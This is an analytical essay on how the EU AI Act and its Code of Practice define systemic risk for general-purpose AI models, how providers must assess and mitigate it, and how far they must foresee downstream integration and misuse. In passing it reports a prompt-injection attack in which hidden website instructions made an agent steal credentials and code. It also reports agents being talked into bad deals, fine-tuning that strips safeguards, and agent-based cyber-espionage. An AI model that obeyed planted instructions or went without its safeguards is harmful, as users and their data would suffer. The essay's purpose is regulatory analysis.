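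Two other passages give reach more weight. The glossary includes widely used versions of a model in the assessment alongside the most advanced ones, so a cheap, popular version is covered even when a stronger one exists. A recital in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* advises signatories to extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. For example, a provider with 3,000 business users whose number doubles every six months should plan for 12,000 within a year. But the chairs who led the drafting did not see reach as central. In the statement that accompanies the chapter, they call specificity to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition and ask the Commission to confine the obligations to risks specific to those capabilities.

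### Designation because of impact

The Commission may both apply the Annex XIII criteria and update them by delegated act under *Article 52*(4) of the EU AI Act. There is no public record of it designating a model because of its users, and it has announced no designation on the annex's other grounds. One likely reason is that most widely used models exceed the computation threshold anyway. The AI Office has begun to use its other powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

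The Commission's power to designate a model would matter more for an older or smaller model that has fallen behind the frontier but still runs inside thousands of products. Article 51(1)(b) allows designation if a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". The wording is odd because point (a) mentions only capabilities, not impact. The lawmakers probably wanted the Commission to be able to act on impact as well, which would also explain why they put user numbers into the annex.

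The provider of such a model would have the duties in Article 55, but perhaps nothing to apply them to. It would have to assess systemic risks, which are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, and its model may lack those capabilities. The provider could therefore accept the designation and report that it found no systemic risk. A court would probably try to avoid that result, since designating a model because of its impact would then achieve very little. The court could hold, for instance, that a designated model counts as having high-impact capabilities for the purposes of the assessment. Nobody will have reason to bring the question to court until the Commission designates a model on this basis.

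### Systemic risk on platforms and in banking

According to Hacker and colleagues, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act lists the systemic risks that very large platforms and search engines must assess, but the Act does not define the term. The list covers illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, effects on elections, civic debate and public security, and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. A platform or search engine counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly active users in the Union, roughly a tenth of the population. Unlike under the AI Act, it does not matter how advanced the service is or whether the harm affects the market.

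Hacker and colleagues think that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. This is hard to dispute for discrimination, which Article 34 of the Digital Services Act covers expressly. They also report a common criticism that the open wording of the article's list of risks leaves much to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. The AI Act's definition has much the same problem, because so much depends on how "specific" and "significant" are interpreted.

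The two laws also address different kinds of spread. Hacker and colleagues call the spread among a platform's users "horizontal" and the spread from a model into the products built on it "vertical". A false story on a social network goes from user to user through sharing and recommendations, while a fault in a model reaches people through the products that contain it. If 2,000 companies build the model into products with 30,000 users each, those products have 60 million users in total, though some people may be counted more than once. No single product comes near the 45 million users that would bring it under the Digital Services Act on the basis of its size, but the AI Act at least puts a duty on the model's provider.

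Some services have both kinds of reach. *EU designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox for enhanced Digital Services Act scrutiny* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary that credits ChatGPT as its writer, reports that the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. Lawmakers were less concerned with markets when they addressed this overlap between models and large platforms in the Omnibus. Recital 32 justifies the Commission's powers over AI in such services by the services' "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms".

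In EU financial law, systemic risk is a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy. The concern is that the whole system breaks down, typically because losses at one institution cause losses at the next.

Like definitions of systemic risk in finance, the AI Act's definition refers to effects on the market, but it does not require a chain reaction. Under the Code, too, the ability to cascade is only a contributing characteristic. In the recruitment example, no lost place causes another and no system collapses, so a financial regulator would see 25,000 separate losses. Under Article 3(65), however, losses that merely add up can still amount to a significant impact if they meet the other conditions.

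### A small effect on many people

The effects of political persuasion are harder to add up across people, because the effect on each person can be tiny. The Code's fourth specified risk is "harmful manipulation", which includes distorting the beliefs of large populations. Appendix 1.4 gives particular weight to long exchanges in which people do not notice the influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of influence on 3,160 people. Their chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation with the chatbot moved it by 21 points.

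On these figures, hidden influence is far weaker per person than open argument, but it doesn't need a willing audience. A chatbot can use it on everyone who mentions politics while getting help with something else, such as a recipe or a tax form. A one-point shift among 21 million users has the same total effect as a 21-point shift among one million, and a popular chatbot may reach the larger audience more easily.

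The importance of the total shift depends first on its direction. This chatbot argues against whatever each user believes. If it did this to a whole electorate, supporters and opponents of the policy would move towards each other, and much of the shift would cancel out. A model that pushed everyone the same way would be more dangerous, even if its effect on each person were just as small. In a referendum with 50.3% in favour, a one-point shift against the proposal among the 40% of voters who use the model would lower support by 0.4 points, to 49.9%, and the proposal would fail. If only 10% of voters used it, support would fall to 50.2% and the proposal would still pass. This assumes that a one-point shift in opinion produces a one-point shift in votes, which is a generous assumption because many people can move slightly on an opinion scale without changing sides.

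Persuasion clearly meets the condition on spread only if the model acquired its slant in training, because every downstream provider then receives the slant and may pass it on without knowing. If a company instructs its own chatbot to argue for a policy, other products built on the same model are unaffected. A distorted vote easily counts as market impact under the constitutional reading. The economic reading requires proof of the economic harm the vote caused, which may be possible for a vote on economic policy but not for one on, say, abortion.

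The Act's text supports judging whether an impact is "significant" by its total, because the impact has to be on the Union market rather than on each person in it, and because reach could never cause a significant impact if small effects did not add up. But adding up small effects without limit leads to absurd results. If an update made a chatbot one second slower for 100 million people, they would together lose more than three years, but no sensible regulator would call that a systemic risk.

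Hacker and colleagues' own criteria for systemic risk include collective harms, such as a loss of trust in all sources of information, which exceed the sum of the individual harms. Article 3(65) does not require this, but the criterion explains why a changed referendum result counts, since everyone has to live with it. The lost seconds do not count because nobody experiences the three years of waiting they add up to. The criterion would be too strict as the only test, because it could exclude many serious injuries that have no further effect on society. A more workable rule would accept small effects if together they change an outcome that people share, and would accept serious individual harms simply because there are many of them.

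By that rule, a one-point shift in opinion would be significant only in the fairly unusual case where people shift in the same direction, the audience is very large and the decision is close. The recruitment example does not depend on these conditions. Losing a place on a shortlist is a real loss to the applicant, the same people tend to suffer it repeatedly, and 25,000 such losses affect who finds work. The AI Office could reasonably call that impact significant, although it would still have to show that the bias is specific to the most capable models.

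## The duty to assess and mitigate risk at Union level

Once a risk meets the definition, the model's provider must act on it. Article 55(1)(b), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". It covers risks from the model's development, its placing on the market and its use. Nearly every phrase leaves something unspecified, and the Code of Practice fills many of the gaps with a procedure that signatories must complete before they release a model.

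### The wording of the duty

A provider must both assess and mitigate systemic risk. One that measures a danger precisely but does nothing to reduce it has not complied, and neither has one that adds filters without finding out what they need to stop. But the article does not set a level to which the risk must fall. Under *Recital 115*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a provider should report a serious incident that its model causes "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks", so the lawmakers evidently did not regard every accident as proof of a breach. The Commission's Guidelines describe the required measures as "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks". A provider with a very dangerous model therefore has to do more than one whose model barely falls within the systemic-risk class.

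The word "possible" covers harm that has not happened and may never happen, so a provider cannot wait until harm occurs to assess a risk. But Article 3(65) refers to effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable", which excludes pure speculation. One of the Code's recitals invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data.

"At Union level" could describe either the assessment or the risks. If it describes the assessment, the provider must consider the Union as a whole, not only each customer or country separately. If it describes the risks, they must be large enough to matter to the whole Union, so a danger confined to one town would not qualify. Point (b) is addressed to companies, which counts against reading the phrase as merely dividing work between the Commission and national authorities.

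A judgment on the Digital Services Act offers some guidance on scale. In *Amazon v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court rejected the argument that marketplaces do not create systemic risks as financial institutions do. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026), the court held that the law concerns risks to society as a whole, insofar as they may affect a significant part of the Union's population. Marketplaces can create such risks even though they are independent of one another. In *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, Palumbo also concludes that the judgment concerns large-scale societal risks and rejects the analogy with finance.

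The judgment cannot settle which AI risks are systemic, because the AI Act has its own definition of systemic risk, with conditions that the Digital Services Act lacks. But the judgment supports measuring "Union level" by the share of the population that a risk may affect. It also weakens any argument that separate losses at 25,000 employers cannot be systemic because no loss causes another.

The Code's glossary defines a "source" of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to the risk, alone or in combination with others. Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 features of the model's configuration and surroundings. Propensities are tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as discriminatory bias, hallucination and unreliable performance. A provider may well conclude that hallucination is not itself a systemic risk, but it still has to consider whether hallucination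 contributes to one. For example, false answers about where and when to vote could add to a risk to democratic processes.

Risks from development can arise before anyone outside the company has used the model, for instance if someone steals its weights during training. Placing the model on the market adds risks that depend on how the company releases it, since a provider can close a customer's account but cannot recall downloaded weights. Use is the broadest of the three origins. Article 55 does not specify whose use counts, but the Code's glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors". The employer's use of the recruitment tool therefore counts, as far as the model provider could reasonably foresee it, even though the two companies have never dealt with each other.

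The duty also lasts as long as the model does. Under Recital 114, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", whether they supply the model on its own or inside a product. Under the Commission's Guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and includes whatever the provider later does to it, such as fine-tuning or compressing it. A provider that updates its model every month therefore has one model with all its users, not a separate model for each update. For continuous assessment, the Commission accepts ongoing checks combined with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, so providers need not do a full assessment every day.

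### From a list of risks to a decision

*Regulating AI Agents* describes the Code's version of this duty as a structured process for deciding whether a company may develop a model, deploy it or keep it in use.

Under the European Commission's Code, the process starts with a Safety and Security Framework, in which the signatory describes how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. The signatory must confirm this document within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release.

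The signatory then identifies the model's systemic risks. It draws up a list under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It examines the nature and sources of each risk on the list and keeps those that are systemic. Four "specified systemic risks" skip this filter, because every signatory has to include them:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop.
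- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Financial authorities have also taken up the third of these. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, issued a warning titled *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026).

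For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm might come about. A cyber offence scenario might describe a criminal group using the model to find a flaw in hospital software and lock patient records in several countries. The signatory then gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as research literature, incident databases and interviews with people affected by AI, and also tests the model. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. Under the Code, 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that independent external evaluators play a key role. A signatory can do without them if its model is similar to one already found safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

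The signatory uses this evidence to trace the path from the model to the harm and to estimate the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range of figures. Suppose the signatory puts the chance of the hospital attack at 1% to 3% a year and the damage at €2 billion to €5 billion. The expected loss is then between €20 million and €150 million a year. This range is so wide that the decision depends heavily on how cautious the signatory is.

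The signatory normally uses "systemic risk tiers" to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it must define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, a lower tier might be the ability to find known flaws in software, and a higher one the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. The Framework describes the safeguards that each tier requires.

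The signatory must also leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the test, the test may have missed something, or users may get around the safeguards. For example, if a tier begins at a score of 50% and the model scores 45%, a signatory whose past tests came out ten points too low should treat the tier as reached.

The signatory may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce the risk, if necessary by withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and then repeat the assessment. It sends its reasons to the AI Office in a Model Report, which it must update when those reasons no longer hold. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

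CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers themselves decide how much risk is acceptable. In its view, having to set the criteria in advance at least keeps them from loosening the criteria just before a release. This protection is limited because a signatory can revise its Framework, though it must explain the change and send the new version to the AI Office. Still, CSET reports that reviews of the leading companies found almost no defined thresholds for acceptable risk, so even thresholds the companies chose themselves would be an improvement.

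Other critics object to the delegation itself. How much risk of an epidemic Europeans should accept is hardly a technical question. Palumbo, in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, examines the AI Act and the Digital Services Act under the Meroni doctrine, which limits how far EU institutions may delegate discretionary powers to outside bodies. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, fears that developers will use their expertise to narrow systemic risk to what they can quantify and model. The AI Office can reject a company's reasoning, which answers part of the objection, but it will usually be responding to limits the company has set.

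### Fifty errors a month

A hypothetical example shows why the scale of the assessment matters. Suppose 10,000 companies in the Union build the same model into their products, and each has 5,000 users a month. If the model makes an average of one grave error a month for every million users, each company can expect an error every 200 months, or about every 17 years. Together the companies have 50 million users, so the Union can expect 50 errors a month, or 600 a year.

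If the errors are independent, about 580 of the 10,000 companies will see at least one in a given year, and only about 17 will see two or more. Nearly every company that sees an error will therefore have good reason to think it a fluke. Tests before release would probably miss the problem too. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million simulated user-months without an error. Only someone who collects reports from across the Union after release can see the pattern.

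The number of these errors does not by itself make them a systemic risk in law. Suppose each error is a wrong dose of medicine that puts someone in hospital, and older models made two such errors per million user-months, so the new model is safer per use. On the level reading of "specific", which compares the risk with that of less capable models, the provider could argue that this risk is not systemic. The provider might still have to report individual cases as serious incidents.

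Now suppose the numbers are the same but the error is different. The model can operate banking software on its own, and once per million user-months it sends someone's savings to the wrong account. Older models could not operate such software, so the risk is much easier to tie to high-impact capabilities. The fault also passes from the model into all 10,000 products.

Even then, the impact on the Union market may be too small to be significant. If the average loss is €20,000, the 600 errors cost €12 million a year, which is minor for an economy of some 450 million people. The AI Office would have to argue that 600 serious individual losses are significant because of their number, or that they could undermine trust in electronic payments.

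### The case for a population-level duty

On a population-level reading, the provider has to assess effects summed over all uses and all the people affected. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Article 55 names the Union as the scale of the assessment, and a danger that is negligible for each customer may be considerable for the Union.
2. Risks may stem from the model's use, including use by other companies, and the amount of use determines how often a fault does harm.
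3. Article 3(65) includes reach in the definition of systemic risk.
4. The Code's glossary defines "model" as all the versions that "in aggregate, constitute the systemic risk(s) stemming from the model", including those in wide use.

If these premises hold, a provider cannot assess a systemic risk properly without estimating its total effect in the Union.

The third premise has the best support in the recitals. The European Commission's *Recital 110* states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", and it lists reliability and fairness among the factors that influence them. *Recital 111* goes further and would class a model as presenting systemic risks if it has a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach". But the same sentence also says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so either side can cite it.

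The glossary is weaker support because "in aggregate" refers to versions of the model, not to people, and a provider could add up versions without counting users. However, the mention of widely used versions suggests that the drafters thought use affected the risk, since they would otherwise have had little reason to single those versions out.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) make the factual case for counting users. They are concerned with chatbots that gradually shape what people know and believe. A model might tend to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, reinforce gender stereotypes in stories, or favour American cultural norms. Each conversation matters little, but the effects add up over millions of users. Röttger and colleagues expect such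 risks to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but they think the harm is almost certainly already happening. Tests for deliberate misuse are unlikely to find this harm because it comes from ordinary use.

Their study also gives the other side an argument. They stress that a model need not be at the frontier to cause this kind of harm, because any reasonably capable language model can be biased. But if a mediocre model with many users does the same damage, it is hard to call the risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues argue convincingly that lawmakers should care about a model's reach, but less convincingly that Article 3(65) already covers the harms they describe.

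The Code's acceptance tiers raise a further objection. A model has the same capabilities whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, so a tier based on capabilities alone does not change with the number of users. The four specified risks are also mostly rare catastrophes, not small harms that accumulate. The working group chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, which fits a law about exceptional capabilities better than one about popular products.

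The tiers are less of an obstacle than they appear, because Measure 4.1 allows a signatory to add risk estimates and other metrics to them. The decision must also take account of all the evidence, including the estimated probability and severity of harm. If tiers do not suit a risk outside the four specified ones, the signatory can use other criteria. For the misdirected savings, it could set a limit of ten errors a month in the Union. With 50 million users, the model could make no more than one error per five million user-months, a fifth of its present rate. If the company expected its users to double within a year, a sensible safety margin would lower the permitted rate to one per ten million.

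The number of users matters even when the focus is on catastrophes. Suppose one person in 20 million wants to cause an epidemic and could do so with the model's help. There is about a 0.5% chance that a model with 100,000 users has such a person among them, while a model with 50 million users would have two or three on average. This calculation overstates the effect of user numbers, because someone planning an attack would look for the most helpful model, not just the most popular. But a provider that ignored its user numbers would still underestimate the risk.

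Measure 7.6 is perhaps the best argument against the capability-only reading. It gives a material change in the model's use, or in its integration into AI systems, as an example of grounds for updating the Model Report. That would make little sense if only capabilities mattered, because a model can spread from one industry to ten with no change in its capabilities.

The population-level reading is therefore persuasive for risks that already meet the definition, but a risk that is not specific to high-impact capabilities falls outside the definition, however large the total. The Code leaves room for a signatory to decide whether a risk is acceptable by relying on capability tiers, without calculating a total. The AI Office could then reasonably ask how a tier shows that a risk is acceptable when the harm depends mainly on how many people use the model.

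### What providers publish about total effects

Companies' published frameworks pay more attention to single catastrophes than to accumulated harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition counts effects across a population, but the company's most closely tracked categories included only capabilities whose harm would also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Small errors that build up over months would usually fail that test. The same version moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other company policies. Three months later, the Code made harmful manipulation a specified risk, so OpenAI, as a signatory, now has to assess it.

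The AI laboratory Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The new threshold concerned models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm "at severe scale". It combined a capability with the extent of the harm, as Measure 4.1 allows, but did not specify a number of people affected or refer to the Union.

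Reports on individual models tend to give rates instead of totals. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes results on a standard set of questions on social bias. To turn such a result into an estimate for the Union, one would need to know how often people use the model for decisions where the bias matters, and how often a biased answer changes the outcome.

Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents an index that rates 18 models on the Code's four specified risks, using 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks. The index lets users compare a model's average and worst results, which helps them judge how it behaves under pressure. But benchmark scores do not change with the number of people who use a model.

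OpenAI has shown that a provider can estimate how often a rare event occurs across its whole user base. In October 2025 it reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people worldwide. The figure is not evidence that the model caused anyone's distress, and it covers only ChatGPT, not products that other companies have built on OpenAI's models. Still, providers would find it hard to argue that such estimates are impossible for products they run themselves.

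The Model Reports that signatories send to the AI Office may contain more detailed estimates. The public might not see them, because signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit because it leaves outsiders little chance to scrutinise the companies' work.

### Fundamental rights outside the specified list

Fundamental rights are one of the Code's five types of risk, but none of the four specified risks is mainly about them. Hacker and colleagues trace this to a dispute during the negotiations. Some participants wanted systemic risk to focus on extreme dangers to society or human survival, while others wanted equal attention to rights. Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise, but note that the list of specified risks almost leaves rights out. Rights appear only under harmful manipulation, which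 mentions damage to fundamental rights and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics.

Carey reports that an earlier, broader taxonomy, published by Risto Uuk and colleagues in 2024 before the Code was finished, had thirteen categories of risk and fifty contributing factors. He blames the Code's narrower list partly on a preference for risks that engineers can measure. In the draft he examined, risks to fundamental rights were only "for potential consideration". Röttger and colleagues make the same observation about the third draft, whose drafters said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

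The final Code is somewhat stricter than those drafts. When signatories compile their list of possible risks, they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. A signatory that never considered discrimination would not be following the Code. It may still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk, for instance because older models are just as biased, but it cannot conclude this about cyber offence.

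There are reasonable grounds for the difference. Discrimination is harder to tie to the most advanced capabilities, and other laws already prohibit much of it. Röttger and colleagues add that emphasizing bias could make the rules more contentious in some jurisdictions, and that the regulator would need expertise in social effects as well as in security. But these reasons justify caution about enforcement more than caution about what the Act covers.

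The Code's own explanation for the list is less convincing. Appendix 1.4 says that the four risks take account of the "international approaches" in Recital 110. The recital's summary of those approaches includes weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but also "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". The drafters were free to choose among the recital's examples, but the recital does not explain why they left out bias and discrimination.

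The omission matters most at the identification stage, where the signatory decides whether discrimination is a systemic risk at all. The signatory must describe that process in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least check the reasoning. If the signatory decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it can replace capability tiers with a criterion that suits the harm, which it cannot do for the specified risks. In the recruitment example, this could be a limit on how many suitable applicants lose a place on a shortlist across all 50 tools.

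## Foreseeable integration and misuse

A provider has to assess its model's systemic risks before most of the products that will contain the model exist. For example, it can set a limit on lost shortlist places across 50 recruitment tools only if it expects companies to build such tools. The EU AI Act limits this assessment to what is "reasonably foreseeable", but it does not specify how much of other people's behaviour a provider should foresee.

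### Foreseeable effects and foreseeable misuse

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights and society. Article 3(13), which AGORA reproduces, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

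The second definition covers only systems, not models, and depends on an intended purpose. Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The recruitment tool's purpose is to rank applicants. If an employer uses it to decide whom to dismiss, that is misuse, and the software firm should probably have expected it. The underlying language model can perform a wide range of tasks, so neither use departs from its purpose.

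Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes the rules for high-risk systems as requiring providers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and to apply state-of-the-art measures. Article 55 refers instead to "the use" of the model and does not mention misuse, and Article 3(65) concerns effects, whether or not anyone intended the use that caused them. A model provider therefore cannot leave out a harm because it comes from ordinary use or because the user ignored the instructions. But it only has to foresee misuse that could contribute to a systemic risk.

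The definition also covers "actual" effects, so an effect that has already occurred counts even if nobody could have predicted it. A provider that could not have foreseen a risk may have an excuse for not assessing it before release, but not for ignoring it after learning of the harm.

"Reasonably" suggests an objective standard, based on what a competent provider would expect after reading the research and incident reports, not on what the particular provider thought of. The Act does not confirm this reading. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, as saying that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

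Recital 110, in the European Commission's online edition, lists several factors that influence systemic risk, including "conditions of misuse", the model's autonomy, its access to tools, "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails". Several of these depend on people outside the provider's company. A downstream provider decides which tools the model can use, and someone who downloads the model may remove its safeguards. Since the lawmakers named these possibilities, a provider can hardly argue that they are unforeseeable in general, though it can still argue about the details.

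### Assumptions about other companies' products

The Code's Safety and Security Chapter applies to models, not systems, but Recital (b) provides that the assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, other software into which companies may integrate the model, and the computing resources available when it runs. The architecture is how a product's parts fit together, for instance whether a second model checks the first one's answers.

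The same model can do more for a user with a larger computing budget. Suppose a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack in 5% of attempts. Someone who tests it once will probably conclude that it cannot do this. A user who can pay for 50 attempts, and check each one, has about a 92% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

A provider rarely knows in advance how others will use its model and integrate it into AI systems, so it has to make assumptions. Under Measure 7.3(1)(b) of the European Commission's Code, the provider must explain these "uncertainties and assumptions" in its Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires it to add the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold.

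Measure 7.6 covers updating the report when an assumption fails. The grounds for an update include a material change in the model's use or integration, and access to additional tools or more computing power. If the provider makes the change itself, for instance by giving the model a web browser, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. If customers make the change, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it, so the timing depends on what the provider can learn about downstream use.

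These measures give providers a reason to state their assumptions vaguely. A provider that writes that customers will use its model only to answer questions must reconsider when they start using it to make payments, but almost nothing could disprove an assumption that they will use it "in a variety of business settings". The Code also does not define "materially". The AI Office could address both problems by asking for more precise assumptions when it receives the Model Report, and it would be better placed to do so then than after an accident.

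### A customer service chatbot

Suppose an online furniture shop builds a chatbot on a leading model to answer questions about deliveries and returns. The model provider can foresee that the chatbot will occasionally invent a returns policy and that customers will ask it about other things. The provider can also foresee that someone will ask the chatbot for help with a nerve agent, hoping that a small company's product has weaker safeguards than the provider's own. The shop is poorly equipped to prevent this. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that having the provider block prohibited content in the model is more reliable than relying on every downstream developer to build overlapping safeguards.

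If the shop reaches the model through the provider's servers, the provider can still filter requests and answers after release, train the model to refuse more often, or suspend the shop's account. Measure 5.1 of the Code also mentions offering tools that other companies can use to reduce the risk.

It is entirely foreseeable that a shop's chatbot will invent a returns policy, but this is almost certainly not a systemic risk. It is less clear how closely the provider must study such products, and whether it can treat chatbots as a single group or must consider those for shops, banks and crisis helplines separately. One of the Code's recitals requires scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk, so a general description will probably be enough for furniture shops, but a crisis helpline should have its own scenario.

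The shop may later allow its chatbot to issue refunds and change delivery addresses. This is not a material change in the model's integration if only one shop does it. But if thousands of shops do, and the provider assumed in its Model Report that chatbots only answer questions, the provider has good reason to revise the report.

### An agent with tools and credentials

A chatbot that can issue refunds is close to being an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little supervision. The European Commission does not treat agents as a separate legal category in its published answer on them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems both apply. The Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk.

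If an accounting firm gives an agent access to its email and bank account, the model provider can foresee that the agent will sometimes pay the wrong invoice and that a fraudster will send an email containing hidden instructions to transfer money. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts how attackers have already used this method against Google's Antigravity agent, hiding instructions in a website that made the agent steal the user's credentials and code. Any provider can now predict this type of attack, even though nobody could have predicted that particular website.

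The article nevertheless argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of agent design, tools and surroundings. Its main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing an agent in the provider's own surroundings may therefore reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

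*Regulating AI Agents* states that the researchers could not have anticipated the customers' creative methods. That is fair for specific requests, such as the one for fish. But the first experiment had already shown that people could talk the agent into bad deals, so it was foreseeable that journalists would try. The provider of a model for such agents could have planned for customers who bargain in bad faith, even if it could not predict their specific requests.

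After release, a provider that hosts the model can restrict its use of tools or cut off suspicious accounts. But filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and an agent can do harm through steps that each look harmless, such as reading a mailbox, preparing an invoice and paying it. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Code's controls on access give providers no influence over how customers build the model into agents once they have access. This seems too strong for hosted models, because Measure 4.2 calls for signatories to tighten licences or usage restrictions if a risk becomes unacceptable. Still, the provider will usually not know whether an accounting firm has allowed its agent to make payments from a bank account or only to view it.

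The law is least clear about who has to deal with that difference. The accounting firm decides on the permissions, but the Act requires little of deployers even for high-risk systems, while the model provider has a continuous duty but can see little of what its customers do. The 2026 Omnibus improved cooperation in cases where a company changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. That company becomes the system's provider, and the original provider must supply documentation and technical access unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system in this way. The amended provision concerns a system's purpose, so it does not settle who is responsible when a company merely gives a model new tools. In its answer on agents, which predates the Omnibus, the European Commission called its regulatory considerations "only preliminary".

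### A use the licence forbids

Prohibiting a use in a model's licence does not relieve the provider of having to foresee it. For example, a consultancy might use a model to write personal messages to millions of voters even though the licence prohibits political campaigning. If anything, the prohibition is evidence that the provider foresaw this use. Even for an AI system, the prohibition would be no defence, because misuse by definition departs from the intended purpose. The defence is weaker still for a model, since Article 3(65) concerns effects and makes no exception for users who break a contract.

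The European Commission's Code takes the same approach, listing "inappropriate use of the model" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Its examples of monitoring include collecting information about breaches of use restrictions and the incidents that follow. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems, which *Regulating AI Agents* summarises, a disclaimer in the terms of service does not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the provider's materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. These guidelines offer only an analogy, because they are a draft and concern systems rather than models. Still, it would be odd if a disclaimer protected a model's provider when it does not protect the seller of a chatbot that uses the model.

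A licence term can still count as mitigation to the extent that it works. If 100 consultancies want to use the model for campaigning, 70 might obey the licence and the provider might detect and cut off 20 more. The assessment should then include the remaining 10, as well as whatever the 20 did before the provider caught them. Some users will not care about the licence. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group, most likely sponsored by the Chinese state, had used agents based on Claude for cyber-espionage.

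A provider that hosts its model can close accounts or give access only to customers it has vetted. It is uncertain how hard the provider must look for breaches. Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring and lists methods, but a signatory only has to take the list into account. A provider that prohibits a dangerous use but never checks for breaches would have trouble showing that it meets this requirement.

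### Downloadable weights without safeguards

If a provider publishes its model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and someone may fine-tune it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Such fine-tuning is clearly foreseeable. Recital 110 mentions the removal of guardrails, and Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's Code requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust against "fine-tuning attacks", taking into account how the provider releases the model.

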